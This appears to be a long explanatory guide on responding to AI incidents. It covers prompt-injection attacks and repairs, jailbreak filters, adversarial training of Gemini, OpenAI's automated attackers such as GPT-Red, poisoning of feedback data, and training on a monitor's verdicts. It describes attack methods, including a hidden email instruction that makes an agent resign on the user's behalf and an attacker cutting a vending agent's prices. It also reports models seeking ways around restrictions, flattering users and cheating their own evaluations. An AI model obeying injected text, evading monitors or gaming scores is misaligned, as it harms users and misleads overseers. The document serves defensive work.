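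In late August OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and stop every running copy of a given test. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its reviewers had also dismissed some genuine warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff had let the test continue in June. These few cases come from companies that chose to publish them, so they can't show how common such gaps are elsewhere. But an organisation that only uses AI is unlikely to be better prepared than the companies that build it.

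A team can measure part of its readiness with a drill, which would probably teach it more than rereading the playbook. The email assistant's team could plant a harmless hidden instruction one evening and time how long it takes someone to notice, reach a person with the authority to act, and remove the send-mail tool.

Teams should also practise the investigation. When Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, it first tried commercial language models. The vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, within the company. Hugging Face now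 advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

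## Turning incidents into repairs

Removing the send-mail tool stopped the assistant from forwarding more invoices, but employees want the tool back. Before restoring it, the team needs a repair and evidence that the repair works on more than the one email they know about.

### From one failure to a set of tests

When the investigators replayed the incident with the hidden instruction present, the assistant forwarded the invoices in 12 of 100 replays. That rate is the baseline for judging any fix. Modest improvements take many replays to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 12% to 6% at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 360 replays of the old version and 360 of the new one.

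The team then searches the logs for other cases where the model obeyed text that the user only wanted it to read. They may find, for example, a calendar invitation that got the assistant to share a file. If they search only for emails that mention invoices, they will probably end up with a fix that works only for those emails. Grouping cases too broadly, such as under "the assistant did something unwanted", leaves the team with nothing specific to test.

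A few real cases are not enough to train or test a repair, so the team generates variants, usually with another language model that changes the wording, language, hiding place and attacker's goal. They use some variants to build the repair and keep the rest for testing. Holding back a whole kind of attack, such as every attack hidden in a calendar invitation, is safer than holding back a random selection, because randomly chosen test variants may differ from the training variants by only a few words. A good score may then just mean that the repair has memorised the wording.

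Next they choose where to make the repair and run regression tests on the held-back variants, earlier incidents and ordinary jobs. If the repair passes, they release it to a few users first and watch the logs. A quiet period after release is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it may seem. If attacks had been succeeding three times a month on average, a month without a successful attack would still occur about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05) even if the repair had no effect.

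### Where to make the repair

There are four main places to repair the assistant. The times below are rough estimates for a team that already has the necessary tools.

| Place | Time to release | What the repair affects | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hours | Every session of the product, to the extent that the model follows them | The model becomes too cautious about similar legitimate jobs |
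| Filter | Hours to days | Text that resembles the examples behind the filter | The filter blocks some harmless text |
| Permissions | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the tool or the data, in any wording | Some jobs fail or wait for a person to confirm them |
| Model weights | Days to weeks | Potentially every product that uses the model, and some attacks nobody has seen | Behaviour can change on unrelated tasks |

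New instructions are easy to try, but small details affect how well they work. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of telling Google's Gemini 2.0 model about prompt injections. A warning placed after the untrusted text, just before the model answered, worked much better than an explanation with examples placed before the text, which barely helped.

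Only permissions work even when neither the model nor a filter recognises the attack. That makes them attractive as a defence against prompt injection, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned may never be fully mitigated. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, the centre advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the impact. But permissions rely on ordinary software, which also has flaws. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI had to patch ChatGPT's restrictive Lockdown Mode after researchers bypassed it with pop-ups.

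The right place for a repair depends on the flaw. When the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers. A single incident may also need several repairs. The assistant's team could require confirmation for outside addresses today, add a filter this week and retrain the model for the next release. They could then test whether the retrained model still needs the confirmation step.

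### Building a filter from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a team can get from observing a single jailbreak. Their premise was that no defence would stop every jailbreak, so developers should get good at blocking each new kind soon after it appears.

They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that checked incoming requests. For each strategy, another language model saw one successful example, summarised how it worked and wrote similar attacks aimed at other harmful goals, up to 1,000 attempts in all. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. They then compared five repairs:

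- training the filter further on the generated attacks and on harmless requests;
- having a language model write text-matching patterns (regular expressions);
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the requests;
- showing the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new request;
- adding a defensive instruction to the end of each user's request.

Further training of the filter worked best, cutting the average success rate of attacks like the observed ones by 99.6%. The researchers also tested variants that the filter had not seen. For example, if the observed attack hid a request in a simple letter-shifting code, the unseen variant used Morse code. The average success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%. The text-matching patterns also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on unseen ones than the filter did, as expected of a method that matches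 the surface of a text.

Training the filter on the full set of generated variants, rather than on copies of the one observed attack, reduced the attack success rate across both test sets from about 12% to about 1.3%. Adding more variants helped the trained filter more than using a more capable model to write them.

All five repairs increased refusals of harmless requests, though the trained filter did so only slightly. The filter's increase may be larger on other requests, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The filter may have learned what requests in that collection look like. A company would want to repeat the test on its own traffic.

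The larger uncertainty is how well the method works against real attackers. Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could probe the repaired filter until something worked. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks around it. The method also needs someone to notice the first successful jailbreak, and it does nothing about the harm from that one. This may be acceptable if an attacker needs many sessions to do damage, but not if a single answer or one email with the invoices attached is enough.

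### Training Gemini on attacks

A filter leaves the model behind it as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training tries to change the model itself, and Shi and colleagues used it to develop Gemini 2.5. They built the training data in three steps:

1. They wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email while it had access to invented private information.
2. Automated attackers searched for hidden instructions that made the model leak this information, and the researchers put thousands of successful ones into the conversations.
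3. For each successful attack, they produced a good answer by giving the model the warning described above. A second model, which saw the user's request and the answer but not the attack, removed answers that still strayed from the request.

The model therefore used the answers it gave with the warning to learn how to behave without it. Training on its own answers also kept the model close to its normal behaviour, which reduced the risk of side effects. The researchers also added reinforcement learning, which didn't require prepared answers.

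They trained the model on attacks through the email tool and kept the calendar tool for testing. Then they ran fresh attacks on the new model. Two of the attack methods, TAP and Actor Critic, write in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of odd-looking tokens that happen to work. These are the success rates at stealing a passport number:

| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
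|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, but the table shows the average attack success rate falling from 89% to 42%, which is a drop of 47 percentage points, or slightly more than half. An attacker who picks the best of the three methods still succeeds 94.6% of the time through the calendar, so the repair changed very little for that attacker.

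It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability may have made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

Published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Before running the fresh attacks, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts with attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, and they write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. A regression test made from old incidents has the same weakness. It can show that a known attack has stopped working, but the team also needs someone to try new attacks on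 the repaired version.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had reduced it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this test a few lines of instructions did far more than the training. But because the warning forbids revealing private information, it could also block legitimate requests, such as sending a user's passport number to a travel agent.

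The researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, so serious damage is unlikely. But a general leaderboard would probably not show that a model had become slightly too suspicious of instructions in ordinary emails.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

The filter and the Gemini training both start from known attacks. OpenAI tries to find new attacks on its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, before outsiders do. Atlas can read web pages, click and type in the user's browser, so a hidden instruction on a page or in an email can make it misuse any account the user is logged in to. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop that led to a security update that December.

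The loop starts with an attacker, a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Reinforcement learning suits this task because an attack's success or failure may become clear only after the browser agent has taken dozens of steps.

The attacker can test several drafts of an attack in a simulator before settling on a final version. For each draft, the simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the draft and returns everything the agent thought and did. If the agent noticed the instruction but dismissed it as irrelevant, for instance, the attacker can make the next draft fit the user's task better. Outside attackers don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should need fewer guesses than they do.

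In OpenAI's example, the attacker sends a user an email containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent finds the email, follows the instruction and resigns on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently work, and releases the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it and put it through the same process.

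It is difficult to judge how well this worked because the post doesn't report success rates from before or after the update, how long the repair took, or whether the agent became worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people.

Some outside experts doubt that the loop addresses the cause. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says such testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wants clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. In its research on the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI trains models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. To limit what the agent can do, OpenAI advises users to keep it logged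 out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow tasks and check its requests for confirmation. Checking these requests is the weakest safeguard, given how rarely the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

### What a stronger attacker found

Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) provided some of the missing numbers for a different set of models. It describes an attacker that the company trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and still finishing the user's task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could earn their reward by refusing to do anything.

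GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 model in 84% of a set of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also worked outside simulations. OpenAI let it practise on a copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, then attack the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order.

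OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The 0.05% is the least informative of these figures, because the model had trained on attacks from the same source. The Gemini results show how much worse a model can do against an attack developed specifically for it. OpenAI says that its model's general abilities were unaffected and that it did not start refusing more legitimate requests, but all of OpenAI's figures are self-reported.

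Attacks hidden in web pages and developer tools are closer to the email case, and OpenAI reports over 97% accuracy on several tests of them. Even a small failure rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an injection works 3% of the time and the attacker sends it to 100 employees whose assistants all read it, the chance of at least one success is about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), assuming independent attempts.

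### Letting AI agents search for the repair

People still have to decide how to train the model, and finding a method that fixes the failure without breaking something else can take many attempts. Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do this part. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced failures such as political bias and certain jailbreaks with little human help. In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner).

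The study covered ten failures, including deception, prompt injection, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received its scores. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

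The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75% of its gap to 1.00. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a repair that works on only some of them. If a repair closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 20%.

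According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents hadn't known about. The selected methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the researchers let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the email assistant's team has good reason to collect several kinds of attack before retraining anything.

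The comparison with human researchers is less clear, and Chen and colleagues accept that it isn't a direct one. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

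#### Side effects within the margin of error

The detailed results support a weaker claim than Anthropic's summary, which says the agents fixed the failures "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues rejected a method if a model scored clearly below the original on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count.

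The score for following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but together they look like a real decline. If the true effect were zero and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). The real probability is higher because the runs shared test questions and some shared a starting model, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that abilities are unchanged.

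The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method. People can make the same mistake by rerunning regression tests until they pass. If a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing each run, it has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The team should decide the number of runs in advance and record all of them.

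#### From small models to a production model

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. It worked on all ten failures at once, since fixing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

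That is impressive for so little data, but the score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimising for. Anthropic's released model had to satisfy many other requirements. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally go through.

A new incident is harder to repair than any of the ten failures because it has no benchmark yet. The agents need a score they can try to raise, and the researchers list unknown and rare failures as a limitation of the approach. Someone still has to reproduce the failure, decide which cases belong together and write the tests before an agent can start searching for a repair.

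### Restoring the long-horizon model

OpenAI had to build such tests for the model whose internal use it paused because the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. According to the company's July 2026 account, most of the repair was made outside the model's weights.

OpenAI first turned the observed failures into new tests, and found that improving on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. It then added the monitor that follows the whole session, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened. The model got worse at remembering its instructions as sessions grew longer, so OpenAI also trained it to remember them.

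Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that could have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the mild outcome may have been partly luck.

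Replaying old failures is a sensible but limited test. The model doesn't always repeat the same action, so a harmless replay may not have tested the monitor. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. Because it changed the model, the monitor and the users' controls together, the replays can't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI restored only limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could bring back an old failure, so the replays are worth repeating after each one.

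## How retraining on feedback can do harm

In continuous training, much of the data comes from people using the model, whereas a team repairing a model after an incident chooses the training examples itself. Evans and Shorov advise teams to treat every retraining run as a possible weak point, partly because frequent updates leave little time to review each one by hand.

A training pipeline can work as designed and still produce a worse model. Users may supply hostile data, the team may reward the wrong behaviour, or the model may change the data it later learns from. Training can also make a monitor less trustworthy.

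### Hostile feedback

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, quotes a promise that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft had reason to be confident, since some 40 million people were using its Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce. It had also built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, according to its post *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Within 24 hours, a group of users mounted a coordinated attack, and Tay posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took Tay offline, and by that Friday its head of research had apologised, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

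It isn't clear how much Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a model that learned bad behaviour from them. Microsoft's apology mentions "a vulnerability" without describing it. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would copy whatever followed, which a developer can stop by removing the feature. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting users' messages and ended up generating such messages itself, which would fit learning but doesn't prove it. Tay is good evidence that hostile users will turn up on the first day, but weaker evidence about poisoned training.

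A patient attacker is a bigger problem for a system that retrains regularly. Evans and Shorov warn that each cycle may take in manipulated data, and that slow poisoning can degrade a model. User ratings make this easy. Suppose the email assistant's team retrains every week on 10,000 ratings, of which only 40 concern requests to forward invoices. An attacker who adds 60 ratings outvotes everyone else on that subject while supplying 0.6% of the total. A small share of the data can be enough to do harm, as with the poisoned documents in language models' training text.

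Release tests can miss slow poisoning if they compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every month and blocks any version that catches at least one percentage point less fraud than its predecessor. If an attacker lowers the detection rate by 0.8 points a month, every version passes, and after a year the detector catches almost ten points less. Comparing each version with the original would block the second retraining, when the loss reaches 1.6 points. Resetting the drift baseline every month hides gradual change in the same way. The test data must also stay fixed, or at least come from a source that the attacker can't reach. If the bank draws its test cases from the same feedback as its training data, the attacker can poison both.

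The simplest protection is to hold new ratings for two weeks before training on them, which gives the team time to find fake accounts and delete everything they submitted. The team can also limit how many ratings one account contributes, and check any subject on which a few accounts supply most of the ratings. An attacker can open more accounts, but that costs money and leaves more evidence.

Evans and Shorov suggest the monitoring tools Evidently and WhyLogs for deciding whether new data calls for retraining or looks like poisoning. The statistics alone are often not enough to distinguish the two, so it seems unwise to retrain automatically whenever a drift alarm goes off. With automatic retraining, an attacker who can shift the inputs could choose when the model retrains and supply the training data.

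### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Feedback from honest users can also make a model's behaviour worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

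OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, which rates the model's responses using a set of weighted reward signals. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how adding a reasonable signal can reverse the result. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user:

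| Answer | Main reward | User rating | Total with weights 80% and 20% | Total with weights 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once the user rating carries more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, even though neither signal has become less accurate. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so a small change in how the signals are weighted can turn occasional flattery into the model's usual behavior.

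OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update combined changes to feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible but unproven. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change and compare them, and it reports no such experiment.

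#### Why the tests passed

The automated tests before release generally gave good results, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease, and has since called this the wrong decision.

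The good A/B result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's usual measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new model had been trained on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed this bias. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard, so their complaint deserved to be taken seriously even though it was vague.

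#### The rollback and the new rules

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first, and paying users were due to follow later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people were exposed even though the company responded within days.

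Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Under OpenAI's new rules, problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now plans to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

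The rollback restored the earlier model but left the feedback data unchanged. User ratings from April 24 to 29 include thumbs-up for sycophantic answers, and a team that later trained on them would reward the same fault again. Anyone who rolls back a model for this reason should also set aside the feedback collected while it was running.

Better feedback would also help. According to The Decoder, OpenAI believes it gave too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to their satisfaction over time. A team could ask some users a week later whether the advice worked, much as a bank waits to see which payments turn out to be fraudulent. Fewer people would answer, and some would have forgotten the conversation, but someone whose business plan had since failed would be less likely to give flattering advice a good rating.

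### A model that changes its own data

Some models influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a loan applicant it considers likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the data contain more defaults among similar applicants, so the new model may rate them as riskier still.

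Retraining is the standard response to changing data, but here each new model changes the data again. Whether this settles down depends on how strongly the predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank's predictions had no effect, and each point of predicted risk adds b points to the actual rate. If each new model predicts the rate that the bank has just observed, then

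next = 10 + b × current

and, from a first prediction of 10%, the predictions are:

| Retraining | b = 0.5 | b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 61.1 |

With b = 0.5, the predictions approach 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and the distance to 20 halves each time. In general, the stable value is 10 / (1 − b) when b is between 0 and 1. With b = 1.1, the formula grows without limit, though a real default rate cannot exceed 100%.

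#### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Retraining is certain to settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the least that the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1. In the loan example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is b, so the condition is b < 1.

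Settling can still take a long time. With b = 0.8 the stable value is 50, and a bank that retrains monthly would need 27 months to get within 0.1 of it. Retraining less often makes this slower, because b doesn't change and the bank needs just as many retrainings.

If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, makes the same point about each of the theorem's assumptions. One assumption is that the loss curves upwards everywhere, which is generally untrue of neural networks, so the theorem doesn't cover language models. Another is that the same model always produces the same data. This may be roughly true of borrowers, but it describes fraudsters poorly, because they learn from one month to the next even if the bank doesn't change its model.

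Predictions can also swing back and forth. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers may crowd onto it, and if the app predicts a jam, they may stay away. With b = −1 in the formula above, the predictions go 10, 0, 10, 0 forever. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that training on data kept from earlier rounds makes retraining settle for a broader class of problems. Here, an equal mix of data from the last two models gives 10, 0, 5, 7.5, 3.75, 4.4, 5.9 and so on, with ever smaller swings around 5. The same mix doesn't stabilize the loan example with b = 1.1, where predictions still grow without limit, only more slowly.

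#### A stable model can still do harm

At the stable value of 20%, the bank's predictions are perfectly accurate, and monitoring would show no drift or errors. But half of the defaults happen only because of the interest rates the bank set using those predictions.

The model with the lowest error may not be the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, that chance is 0.6 plus 0.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 0.75 is stable because the coin then comes up heads 75% of the time. Yet a forecast of 0.83 has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more biased, and so easier to predict. The two solutions are close together when the model's influence is weak, but a team can't assume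 that a model with falling error is describing the world more accurately.

To find out how much harm its predictions do, the bank needs data that the predictions haven't affected. It could give a small random group of borrowers a standard interest rate whatever the model predicts, then compare their default rate with that of similar borrowers. This would give an estimate of b, which the bank could reduce by responding to risk differently, for example with smaller loans instead of higher rates. The experiment has a cost because some risky borrowers will get cheap loans.

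Fraud detection has a related problem. When the detector blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was genuine. If the bank then records every blocked payment as fraud, the next model learns to repeat the last one's mistakes. Letting a small random share of suspicious low-value payments through would provide the missing labels, but it would also let some fraud through.

### Training on a monitor's verdicts

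If developers train a model on a monitor's verdicts, the model can learn to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well. OpenAI has reported this risk for monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

OpenAI's guidelines, published on September 29, 2026, call for keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning out of the reward. Automated graders, the programs that score the model's work during training, should not see that reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitors can still read it, and the guidelines call for live monitoring that misses as few misaligned actions as possible. The rules cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects them to change as it learns more. They describe what OpenAI considers good practice, so they don't show how consistently its teams follow them.

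The separation is awkward because teams want to act on a monitor's alerts. The same guidelines say that developers should adjust graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. Developers can follow both rules by basing the penalty on what the model did, such as changing a file without permission, rather than on what it wrote while deciding. A team can also use an alert to find and repair the training task that rewarded the behaviour, as Anthropic did when one of its models began writing notes to "the reviewer".

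A team can break the separation between training and monitoring without meaning to. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it has used the monitor to select the model, so the low count is no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well. It would be safer to keep at least one monitor out of both training and selection, and to use it only for a final check.

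OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company tests, during training and before release, whether monitors can still detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A drop in the detection score would be a reason to stop and look for the cause, but the score would no longer be an independent check if a team trained directly on it.

### Slowing the loop down

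The email assistant's team can combine these precautions in its next retraining. It holds new feedback for two weeks, removes ratings from suspicious accounts, and trains on the rest, along with examples from earlier rounds. It then tests the new version against the previous one and against a fixed version from before the invoice incident. Some tests measure behavior the team never rewarded, such as whether the assistant points out a mistake in a draft the user is proud of. The people who write those tests should not share them with the people who tune the training, because a test that the team consults every week gradually becomes another training signal.

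As part of staged release, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to outsiders. Limited internal use exposed the long-horizon model's failures, but whether a small stage reveals a fault depends partly on how often the fault occurs. If an error occurs in one session in 10,000 and the first users produce 2,000 sessions a day, there is about a 94% chance that it will occur at least once in two weeks (1 − e^(−2.8)), though someone still has to recognise it.

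A staged rollout, whatever the size of its stages, is much less useful for catching faults that people enjoy. GPT-4o's sycophancy was common, and the small group that tried the update liked it. To catch such faults, the team could keep a random group of users on the old version for several months and compare the two groups on outcomes such as later complaints and how many emails people have to correct after sending. This only works if the old version is safe enough to keep running.

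All of this makes the model slower to adapt, which is a drawback during an attack. A filter or a narrower permission can help limit the damage until somebody has checked the data and the model can be retrained.

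## Reporting flaws and incidents between organisations

The email assistant's team has fixed its product, but other companies have probably built assistants on the same base model, and the email with the white text may work on those too. If somebody reported the attack to the model's developer, the developer could protect all of them at once. Publishing the attack straight away would be a mistake, because attackers read public warnings too.

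### How software security shares what it knows

Software security settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and allows a limited time for a fix, often a few months, before publishing the details. When a flaw affects several vendors, a neutral coordinator can contact them all and agree with them on a common publication date. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.

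The finder needs somewhere to send the report. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that the report reaches people who can help fix the flaw. Many companies also run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets rules for testing and often promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows them. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. The React flaw was reported to Meta through one.

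A CVE number gives everyone a common way to refer to a publicly known flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the standards that have developed around these numbers since 1999: a naming scheme for products, a catalogue of types of weakness, and a severity score. Companies can use these to check whether they run an affected product and how urgent the fix is. Companies in the same industry also warn each other privately through membership groups, often called information sharing and analysis centres. For example, a bank can warn other banks about a new kind of attack on the day it sees it, without telling the public.

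Hosted AI models don't fit well into flaw reporting, because customers usually can't see which version they are using and nobody outside the vendor can reproduce a problem once the model has changed. Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE entries for machine learning. One was for a language model tool that could run an attacker's code, which is close to an ordinary software flaw. The other was for a Proofpoint email filter whose scores let an attacker build a copy of the model and test attacks on the copy. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the flaw didn't get a CVE number.

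### Widening the idea of a vulnerability

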